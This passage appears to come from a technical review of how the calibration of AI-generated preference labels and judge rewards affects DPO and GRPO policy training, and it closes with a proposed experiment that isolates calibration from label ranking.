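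In another experiment, the policy labeled its own new responses during training. Ordinary DPO made the policy worse when it turned these uncertain preferences into hard labels, while geometric DPO improved it by giving doubtful labels less weight.

DPO can also make the policy overconfident in the tokens it generates, so an overconfident policy is not evidence that its preference labels were overconfident. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) point out in *CATTO* that DPO constrains the relative probabilities of two responses but not the absolute probabilities of their tokens. Adding a loss term that ties token probabilities to accuracy lowered ECE by 2.2% to 7.6% compared with DPO on tests similar to the training data.

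### Rewards taken directly from the labeler

A reward model learns from responses written by the starting model, so its scores can become outdated as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues avoid this by having the labeler score each new response. The reward is the labeler's average score, introduced in the second section, rescaled from the ten-point scale to between −1 and 1.

Using the AI labeler's scores directly as the reward worked better than training a reward model on labels from the same extra-small PaLM 2 model. The direct method's summaries beat the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version with a reward model. When the two were compared with each other, people preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpfulness, the direct method beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the labeler and the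 starting model were the same checkpoint.

The meaning of calibration is less obvious here, because the reward is not a probability that one response is better. If the rescaling is linear, one extra point on the ten-point scale raises the reward by 0.22. With the same KL penalty as before, that would multiply a response's odds by about 68 at the optimum. The size of this effect comes from the choice of scale and need not reflect how many people would notice the difference. But the limited range means that two rewards can differ by at most 2, whereas the log-odds of a label can grow without limit.

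*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses as its reward a judge's estimate of the probability that a solution to a math problem has the correct final answer. The method averages this estimate over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then calibrates it with Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from other models. The target is an answer key rather than human preference, so the results apply only indirectly to constitutional AI.

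Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained with a form of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the reward matters. Training on the judge's rewards raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards from the answer key gave 76.9% and random rewards gave 72.8%, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's rewards and not merely from further training.

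The reward worked less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The mean reward probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The Platt correction had been fitted to answers from problems of mixed difficulty and did not transfer to this harder set. MATH500 accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, though a gap this small could be due to chance.

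Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to this overconfidence, but the high average cannot be the whole explanation. If the judge overstated the probability by 0.11 for every answer to a problem, subtracting the average reward would cancel the error. A more plausible cause is the small difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. In this experiment, the reward also gave partial credit for correct early steps, and correct answers received 0.73 on average while wrong ones received 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. Reducing the gap from 1 to 0.32 has roughly the same effect as tripling the KL penalty. Some wrong answers also scored higher than correct ones, and rescaling the reward would not fix that.

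### Has anyone tested calibration alone?

None of these experiments changes only the calibration of AI preference labels and then measures the trained policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest to varying calibration. They compared their judge with an ordinary one built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and kind of correction, but the ordinary judge read its probabilities from the answer tokens. On the policy's own answers, the ECE was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one.

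The better-calibrated judge produced a policy that was 1.3 percentage points more accurate on MATH500, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to 3.1) includes zero. Even a clear difference could have come from the judge's better ranking of correct answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.956 versus 0.943) rather than from its calibration. Both judges gave probabilities that were too low on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about overconfidence. The researchers used a single random seed and tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI.

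The comparison of ordinary and conservative DPO uses the same winners for both, but it does not show which labels were closer to human vote shares. Softer labels also keep the policy closer to its starting model. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the choice of winner from the softness of the label more carefully, but they studied image classifiers.

A stricter test could keep the labeler's winner for each pair but shuffle its probabilities among the pairs, so a response that won with 0.9 might now win with 0.6. The original and shuffled sets would have the same winners and the same mix of strong and weak labels, so their overall scale would be similar. Only the original set could give stronger labels to the pairs on which people agree more. Researchers would first use human votes to check that it does, then train a reward model and several policies on each set and have people compare the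 policies' responses.
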